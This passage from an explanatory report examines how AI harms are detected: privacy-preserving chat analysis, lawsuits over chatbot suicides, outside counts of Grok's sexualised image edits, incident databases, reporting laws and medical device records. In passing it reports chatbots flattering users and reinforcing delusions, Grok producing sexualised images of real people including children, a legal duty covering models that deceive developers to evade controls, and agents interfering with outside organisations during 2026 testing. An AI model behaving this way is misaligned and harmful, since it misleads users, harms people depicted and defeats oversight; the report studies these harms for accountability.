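Nobody could read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and users would reasonably object if a company's staff tried. Privacy-preserving analysis gives researchers an overall picture of how people use a chatbot without showing them individual conversations. Anthropic has built a system of this kind, called Clio. The method has four main steps:

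1. An AI model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. The system discards any group that contains too few people or conversations, because a very small group could identify someone.
4. Researchers see a label and a count for each remaining group.

For finding new risks, grouping conversations has an advantage over the kind of count that OpenAI published. Like a checklist, software that looks for signs of psychosis finds only what its designers decided to look for, but grouping can reveal a pattern that nobody had named. In a hypothetical case, researchers might find a large group labelled "asks the chatbot to confirm that neighbours are spying on the user", and only then decide to measure how often the chatbot agrees.

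However, the third step can hide rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 200,000, a sample of a million conversations will contain about five examples, and a system that discards groups of fewer than 50 would discard them. Researchers would need a sample of about ten million, and the system would still have to group all 50 examples together.

The descriptions can also leave out important details. A summary such as "user asks for feedback on a business plan" doesn't show that the chatbot praised a terrible plan. To detect flattery, somebody has to instruct the AI model to describe the replies as well as the requests. Even then, a model that is prone to flattery may not recognise it.

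Analysing conversations one at a time also misses harms that build up gradually. Williams and Scurrell argue that emotional dependence and loss of skills develop over months, so tests of single responses can't detect them. Detecting them would require linking a person's conversations over a long period, which would make privacy harder to protect.

They also argue that developers test their models with a typical adult in mind. The people who try to provoke bad behaviour before a release are mostly adult technical professionals, who may recognise manipulation that a child would take for friendly conversation. They propose outside evaluation organised by stage of life, with simulated users, expert testers and monitoring after release. They have not yet shown that this would find more harms, but their criticism fits OpenAI's release checks in April 2025, which relied on experienced staff and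 on what users in general liked.

### What companies don't see or don't publish

A company can see what a user typed, but usually not what the user did next. If someone describes a suicide plan and never returns, the company can't tell from the conversation whether the person got help, lost interest in ChatGPT or died. It may learn of a death only when a relative, journalist or lawyer gets in touch.

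Companies also choose to keep less data for good reasons. ChatGPT offers temporary chats, which OpenAI deletes after 30 days. Deletion protects people who want to discuss something painful in private, but it also makes a user's slow decline harder to trace afterwards.

Many other companies may hardly check for harms at all. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 Gradient Flow survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they had in use for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance. A small firm could therefore offer a chatbot for teenagers without monitoring it, even if the large developer that made the underlying model monitors its own products well.

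OpenAI didn't have to publish its estimates, and companies that publish nothing shouldn't look safer by comparison. But its October figures don't separate teenagers from adults, or new users from people who spend hours a day with the chatbot. They are also a single snapshot, and OpenAI says later measurements may not be directly comparable because its methods will change. A lower figure next time could therefore reflect a new definition rather than fewer people in distress. OpenAI could avoid this by running the old and new methods on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

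### The lawsuits

Families and state governments have sued chatbot companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he used, in ways that encouraged emotional dependence. Seven more private suits followed in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced.

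OpenAI denies liability for Raine's death. In its reply to the court, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Neither the complaints nor the reply establishes what happened in any particular case.

Writers on the subject sometimes state allegations as facts. Williams and Scurrell open their paper by stating that a 14-year-old died by suicide in February 2024 after an AI companion had "cultivated dependency" and ignored signs of suicidal thoughts. Later they write, more carefully, that such companions "have been alleged" to do these things. The death is a fact, but a court would have to establish the companion's part in it.

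Lawsuits can reveal things that questionnaires and company statistics leave out. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, including warnings from its own staff, and a saved conversation can show what a chatbot wrote to one person. But lawsuits come only after serious harm has occurred, and only if someone finds the conversation and can afford to sue, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

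OpenAI's estimates do little to help decide these cases. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, so a death after a conversation with ChatGPT isn't enough to show that ChatGPT contributed to it. A 65% fall in substandard responses also doesn't show that a particular person received a good one.

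## Grok's image editing: the required risk assessment and the outside count

Most chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can seldom count the harmful ones. Grok is a partial exception because it also replies to users publicly on X, the social network owned by its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. EU law required X to assess such risks in advance. Within weeks, outsiders measured what had happened by examining the images.

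### From surge to restriction

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit images on the platform with Grok in one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, dates the surge in use to 29 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

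Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Grok was still generating banned content after the restrictions, according to a September 2026 report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection cited in Hutchinson (2026), *X continues to host CSAM content* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December, and asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

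### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also assess any new function likely to have a critical effect on these risks before deploying it.

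Each platform hires and pays an outside auditor to review its compliance every year. Platforms have to publish their assessments and the audits, which *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand".

The developer therefore still completes the risk report, but with oversight from an auditor and a regulator. The law also names the relevant harms, so the first of the four steps in detecting a harm, having an item that covers it, should not have been the weak one.

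### What X's reports left out

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. The reports' discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and limits on children's access to the platform, which do little for a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

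The omission looks somewhat less damning for the earlier reports, given their dates. The duty to file them began in 2023, and Grok became part of X in December 2024, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). If X filed one report a year, only the third came after that, and even a thorough report in mid-2025 might not have foreseen an editing feature that launched that December. The Act's duty to assess new functions before deployment is meant to cover that gap, so the most important failure is the missing or inadequate assessment due just before the launch.

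Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to include it in its risk assessment either way. Well-chosen questions won't help if a platform can decide which of its systems they apply to. New York employers similarly decide whether their own hiring software needs an audit. An auditor may not make up for this, since it is easier to check what a report contains than to notice a product it leaves out.

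### Where the proceedings stand

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent it the required report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening a case does not prejudge the outcome (PPC Land, a marketing news site).

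X does not appear to have publicly answered the question about the report. In January it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and it did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

Vergnolle still described the investigation as open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have issued preliminary findings, in which it sets out its case and to which the company can reply. Ten months is not unusually slow, since the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta that same day in a case it had opened in April 2024. In a final decision against a company, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

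The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta's first four annual reports identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. If the Commission is right, Meta asked about the harm and knew of it, but did too little about it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also faulted TikTok for inadequately assessing how its feed can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. Both companies can still contest the findings. The cases show that the Commission is prepared to judge the substance of a self-assessment, although it has done so years after the first reports. The OECD, by contrast, only checks that a company has answered every question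 on the Hiroshima form.

### How to count three million images from 20,000

The best-known measurement of the Grok images is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, published on 22 January, two weeks after the period it covers. The group started with the total number of images Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January, about 4.6 million. This is consistent with the newspaper's figure of 4.4 million for the last nine of those eleven days.

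The group then drew a random sample of 20,000 images and used an AI tool to classify them. An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The tool put 12,995 images in this category. Using the unrounded total of 4.62 million that the group's figures imply:

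12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65%, and 0.65 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

That is about 190 images a minute. To count the images of children, the group used AI to find candidates and then had people check that the person depicted was clearly under 18. It found 101 such images. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on the platform, so the estimate is about 23,000.

The margin of error from sampling is small. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the 95% margin is roughly

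1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points,

or about 31,000 images either way. The number of images on the platform hardly affects this margin, because it depends on the size of the sample. Even 1,000 images would have given a margin of three points, which is enough to establish that most of the images were sexualised.

Sexualised images of children were the rarer category, so estimating their number required the larger sample. A sample of 1,000 would have contained about five, too few for a useful estimate. The larger sample contained 101. Chance alone gives that count a margin of about 20 images, so the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

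### Errors that a bigger sample would not fix

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more than sampling. The group reports an F1 score of 95%. This score combines sensitivity (*s*) and positive predictive value (*v*), the two measures used earlier for the sepsis alert:

F1 = 2 × *s* × *v* ÷ (*s* + *v*).

The true share of sexualised images is the flagged share multiplied by *v* ÷ *s*, where *v* is the tool's positive predictive value and *s* is its sensitivity. If both are 95%, the missed images and false alarms cancel out, and 65% is correct. But an F1 score of 95% is also compatible with a *v* of 91% and an *s* of 99.4%, which would make the true share about 59.5%, or 2.75 million images. With the two values reversed, it would be about 71%, or 3.28 million. These values are illustrative, but they shift the estimate by more than eight times the sampling margin.

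On any of these assumptions, Grok produced millions of sexualised images in eleven days. It is harder to say how many of them wronged someone, because the definition included pictures of adults in ordinary swimwear. The group also did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, so it said that it had not assessed consent or whether an original was already sexualised.

Others have dropped that caveat. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, calls all three million images non-consensual. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the bottom, and the group counted sexualised images of children, under a definition that included swimwear, rather than illegal images specifically.

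### Why other counts differ

Three other teams counted separately. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, was the quickest. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), used images collected by 2 January, six days before X's first restriction. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied the weeks after the restrictions.

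| Count | Period | What the team checked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
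| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The first three counts are closer than they seem. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43% of all images (0.53 × 0.81) showed women dressed that way. This is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the two periods barely overlap. The newspaper applied a deliberately conservative estimate to its total of 4.4 million images, which gave 1.8 million.

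The counts of children agree less well. Bouchaud manually identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the campaign group's 0.5%. The gap is too wide to be chance. Differences in dates, differences in definitions or the difficulty of judging a teenager's age from a picture could explain it.

X's restrictions probably contributed to the fall from 65% to 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition. They counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They have no figures from before the restrictions, so they can't measure the change.

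The team did have a person review every conversation that its AI model flagged. The model flagged 2,643 conversations (5.3%), and the reviewer confirmed 1,526 (3.05%). Relying on the model alone would have overstated the count by almost three quarters. As with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, false alarms distort a count most when the thing being counted is rare. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at disturbing images, so the result depends on one person's judgement.

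In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Leaving these out lowers the rate to 2.94%. The remaining requests were probably non-consensual, but the researchers could not verify anyone's identity.

Deleted images are another source of uncertainty. The team could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have removed some of them because they were abusive. If every one had been abusive, the rate would have been

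(1,526 + 1,436) ÷ 51,477 ≈ 5.8%.

The true figure is probably much nearer 3%, but a count that starts late misses anything people have already deleted. Deletion was slow in January. 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still public on the 15th, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

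Fontana and colleagues found that the 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and that the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have found those nine accounts more easily than a university team could, and suspending them would have removed a good part of the abuse in the sample.

### What a public count can't reach

All four teams relied on Grok posting its images publicly. They needed to know roughly how many images there were, or at least to have a sample that did not favour one kind, and they had to collect the images before people deleted them. They did not need xAI's cooperation or any knowledge of how Grok works, so they could detect a harm that X's reports had not mentioned.

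The same method would produce no count for an ordinary chatbot. Nobody outside xAI can draw a random sample from Grok's app and website, and the restrictions in January may have moved some users there. If so, the public count would fall by more than the harm did. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse imagery online, raised concerns about the standalone app, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. But web searches find only the pictures that users choose to share, which can prove that abuse occurs but not how common it is. Only the developer's own monitoring can measure the rate of abuse in private use.

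Public counts also don't measure what happened to the people in the images. Three million images could show a few hundred thousand people or many more, and an image seen by ten people counts the same as one seen by a million.

### Researchers' access to data

The Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. Under Article 40(12), researchers who are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU can ask the company directly for data that anyone can see on the platform. For data that is not public, researchers first need approval from a national regulator, which then requests the data from the company. For X, this is Ireland's regulator, because X has its European base there.

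The Delft team tried the first route in late 2025, asking X for data under Article 40(12) to study the systemic risks of Grok, but X declined. The researchers then set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the latest conversations, about 60,000 a day. The best study of what happened after the restrictions relies on this data. The researchers concede that collecting it probably broke X's rules, and describe it as a last resort.

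Other groups have had similar trouble. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, into AI-made sexual images on the platform. In 2023 Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it collected data for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026, when the group published its Grok estimate. A smaller organisation might not have risked publishing. The newspaper got its image totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects and analyses posts on X.

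In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's action plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Researchers who apply now may therefore fare better than the Delft team did, though the plan's approval does not show that X has begun to grant requests.

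The second route may soon matter more. In 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services with extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Nearly all ChatGPT conversations are private, so public data is of little use for studying the chatbot. Researchers who want to check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress would have to go through the regulator, and would need a way to check them without reading people's conversations.

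## Collections of AI incidents and duties to report them

Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. With most AI systems, they learn about harm one event at a time, from a news story, a lawsuit or a complaint. Incident analysis tries to learn from such events in five steps:

1. Collect reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.
2. Classify them, for example by type of harm.
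3. Look for patterns across many reports.
4. Trace the causes of particular events.
5. Use the findings to write new tests or safeguards.

A form can miss a harm because none of its items names it. Incident reports don't have this weakness, since the person reporting only has to notice that something went wrong. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, and notes that nobody has applied a single classification to the whole of the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections.

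Tracing the causes of an incident requires information that outsiders rarely have. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for the causes of failures by AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, in the system's training, its circumstances (such as the tools it could use) and its handling of the task (such as misinterpreting a request). Investigators need the system's activity logs to check for these causes, but public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered.

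### How two databases gather events

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). Anyone can submit an incident, usually as a news article, and human editors decide what to include. 123 named people had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, so the database's contents depend partly on what a small group reads.

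The OECD's automated incident monitor takes groups of news articles about the same event from a commercial news service. Language models sort these groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It may count an event twice if two articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it also picks up general articles about trends.

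These practices can greatly inflate the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three events remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year. An automated estimate put the number of harmful conversations behind them between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two entries. One covers OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers chatbot characters designed to promote harm. An "incident" in these databases can therefore be one death, a company's statistic or one of several articles about the same lawsuit.

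Reliance on the press also affects which harms the databases record. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will publish it. The database then has to find the report and accept it. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can pass all these stages in a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The people refused credit may never learn why, and journalists may never write about them.

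*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 entries that the AI Incident Database received over about six months. Misuse made up 61% and unreliable outputs 27%. Few entries involved bias or systems that became less accurate as conditions changed, probably because companies seldom disclose such failures. A regulator who set priorities by these percentages would neglect the kind of discrimination that New York's bias audits look for.

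### Why a rising count proves little

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw incident counts and propose a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Incidents are complex, and analysts define and count them differently | Ask a precise question: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period |
| A more dangerous system looks the same as a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
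| Missing data look like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and give no answer if it is too weak |
| Totals depend on how much gets reported | Compare trends, since a constant bias cancels out |

The result is one of five labels. A harm is "escalating" if the rate per use is rising and use is steady or growing, and "mitigating" if the rate is steady or falling and use is growing. It is "concentrating" if the rate is steady or rising and use is shrinking, and "receding" if the rate is falling and use is steady or shrinking. If the evidence is too weak, it is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues estimate that answering one question takes an hour or two.

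An invented example shows how the second problem arises.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Uses of the system | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |

Reports doubled, but the rate per use halved. This assumes that people reported the same share of incidents in both years, because

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share reported.

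If people reported 10% of incidents each year, the true rate fell from 100 to 50 per million uses. But if journalists lost interest and the share fell to 4% in the second year, there were 5,000 incidents that year, and the true rate rose from 100 to 125 per million. The remedy for the fourth problem therefore works only if the share of incidents reported stays the same, which is hard to verify when the reports come from the press.

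Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to several real questions. The best data came from the mandatory crash reports for self-driving cars, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that mileage grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Part of that fall may be artificial, because companies no longer had to report some minor crashes from June 2025.

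They estimated that American users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%. They labelled the harm "mitigating", but their model gave that label a probability of only 58.6%, with a 31.6% chance that the trend was unclassifiable.

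Even that may be too confident, because hardly any of the result comes from incidents. The number of conversations is extrapolated from OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, assuming the same rate for every chatbot over two years. The rate of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so 4 million is probably far too high. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation mostly repeats what OpenAI had reported about its own products.

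The method could not classify the trend in deepfake scams or in AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, because criminals don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Labeling these trends "unclassifiable" is more useful than giving a misleading answer. Better data would have to come from the companies themselves, and new laws require some of them to report.

### What the law requires companies to report

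| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
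| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The same as in California | 72 hours |

None of the three laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports. EU reports go to national authorities or the AI Office, with no requirement to combine them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The European duty will cover the most systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but in practice it will probably begin later. The 2026 amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.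 Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the amendment doesn't seem to have postponed it, but no systems will legally count as high-risk until December 2027, so providers will have none to report on before then.

Incident reports will matter especially for systems that no outsider has assessed. The Act's 2024 text allows providers to assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas of use. In the eighth, biometrics, self-assessment depends on official technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, standards bodies had published only one of these by October 2026, on quality management. For now, a biometrics provider would therefore have to use an outside body. For most other providers, the authorities may first learn from a serious incident that a self-assessment was wrong.

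Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale, but the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for these reports to include the chain of events and the root causes. Such reports could support the fourth step of incident analysis far better than news articles can. The 2026 amendment also directs some other incident reports to the AI Office, which, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), now supervises AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, and AI within very large online platforms.

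California's and New York's laws are much narrower and cover only a handful of developers. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Its earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but legislators replaced this with California's definition. When the governor signed the law in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours. Neither law would require a report about an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o, because flattery is neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control.

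### Medical devices: the longest record

The longest record of incidents with AI products comes from American medicine. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and about malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and the reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. A BioMérieux machine that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The four largest product categories in the study's breakdown together have 776 reports, or 82%, which doesn't support its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

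The makers of these products may be more careful about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so the concentration of reports doesn't show that the products are dangerous. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended staff.

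None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event. The date is missing in 32% and the reporter's occupation in 30%, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters particularly for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another, as the Epic sepsis alert did.

The labels are also unreliable. Manufacturers classified two events as deaths, but according to the reports, neither death was related to the device. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, but later traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

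Even complete and accurate incident reports would miss some of the most important failures. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. No single patient's result proves the device wrong, because one in five people with an 80% chance should turn out to be healthy. To detect this kind of failure, somebody has to monitor the device in the field and compare its predictions with the outcomes for the whole group, as the Michigan researchers did for sepsis.

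Recalls are a rough test of how much MAUDE reveals. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. They also searched manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where they found a report or notice | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
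| MAUDE and the European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to be recalled as those without one (27% compared with 2.7%). So the records contain information about risk, though some notices may have announced the recall itself. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had no match in either source. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have overlooked some. Still, a regulator who had waited for incident reports would probably have missed many of the recalled devices.

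### Have incident collections revealed new risks?

None of these studies documents a convincing example of detection, in which the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor brought a harm to light before journalists, researchers or the company had recognised it. This is partly because somebody has usually written an article about an event by the time it reaches these collections. They could still be the first to reveal a pattern across scattered events, but nobody seems to have shown that they have. Mengesha and colleagues write that their own method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

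Mandatory reports have a better record. For example, crash reports led to Avride's recall. NHTSA received reports of even minor crashes, which would rarely make the news.

The most useful pattern in the medical records is that problems with how people use devices are associated with recalls and harm. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems of use, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected, but only 31 of the other 872. In an earlier study of MAUDE reports, Correia and colleagues found that users' errors were especially likely to cause harm. A test of the software's accuracy before sale would miss these errors, so this is the kind of harm incident reports ought to reveal. But both studies looked back over many years of reports, and it was already well known that people misuse medical equipment.

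Classification can also hide new risks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* reports that all 133 incidents fitted its categories, and presents this as evidence that the scheme is sound. But almost any new trick fits a category as broad as "misuse", so the person sorting the reports may never notice that it is new. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of failures by AI agents, takes a better approach. It assigns incidents to a published list of security problems and marks those that don't fit. Reviewers can then look for new risks among the marked incidents.

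Incident collections have been more useful for checking risk lists that companies had already written. Publicly traded American companies must describe their important risks in official filings, and can face legal liability if they mislead investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates. It compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved, sorting both into the same 24 types of risk.

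For 950 of the incidents, or 50%, the company named that type of risk neither in its filings before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Differences in how many risks companies list don't fully explain this gap, because it also appears within a single company. Alphabet had named the type of risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its harms to society.

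The filings are for investors, who may reasonably care more about a faulty product than about damage to public debate, so they don't show what the same companies would write on a form about harm to the public. The comparison also favors the companies, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Companies have been naming more types of risk. The share of incidents that no filing covered fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This could mean that companies understand their products better, or that their lawyers now list every risk they can think of. Similarly, companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

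The study also tested the fifth step, using what has been learned. In 1,049 cases, the company had not named the type of risk before the incident. The company added the risk to its next filing, or reported the incident, in only 99 of these cases (9%). Companies may have fixed the problem without telling investors, but the filings contain little sign that incidents lead companies to add items to the list. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

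### Reports that come before the harm

A drawback of incident reporting is that somebody usually has to be hurt first. The first report can still protect other people, especially with software, because the same fault can recur wherever the product is in use. But it comes too late to help the first victim, and after a catastrophic failure there may be no opportunity to use what was learned.

In aviation, safety reporting covers near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are far more common than crashes and can reveal the same problems, such as a confusing instruction. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report dangerous situations in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days.

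Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident both require actual harm. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The FDA's malfunction rules also cover events in which nobody was hurt, but *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which only 4% described near misses.

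Aviation's reporting system may be hard to copy. A pilot usually knows when two planes have come too close, but a doctor who ignores a wrong prediction, or a user who dismisses a chatbot's bad advice, may not realise there is anything to report. Automated monitoring could find some of these cases, but not all. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

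Pilots also have personal reasons to report, since they are on the plane and a prompt report can protect them from punishment. AI companies would need a comparable incentive, because a record of near misses could become evidence against them in court. Regulators could offer lighter penalties or confidentiality for prompt reports, but with confidentiality the public would see less of what went wrong.

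## Outside testing and investigation of the most capable models

In 2026, AI agents interfered with outside organisations while OpenAI, Anthropic or a British government institute was testing them. Hardly any of these incidents involved a product that customers were using, so a form about a finished product would not have covered them. The incidents took from days to months to notice.

| What happened | When | Who noticed | How long it took |
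|---|---|---|---|
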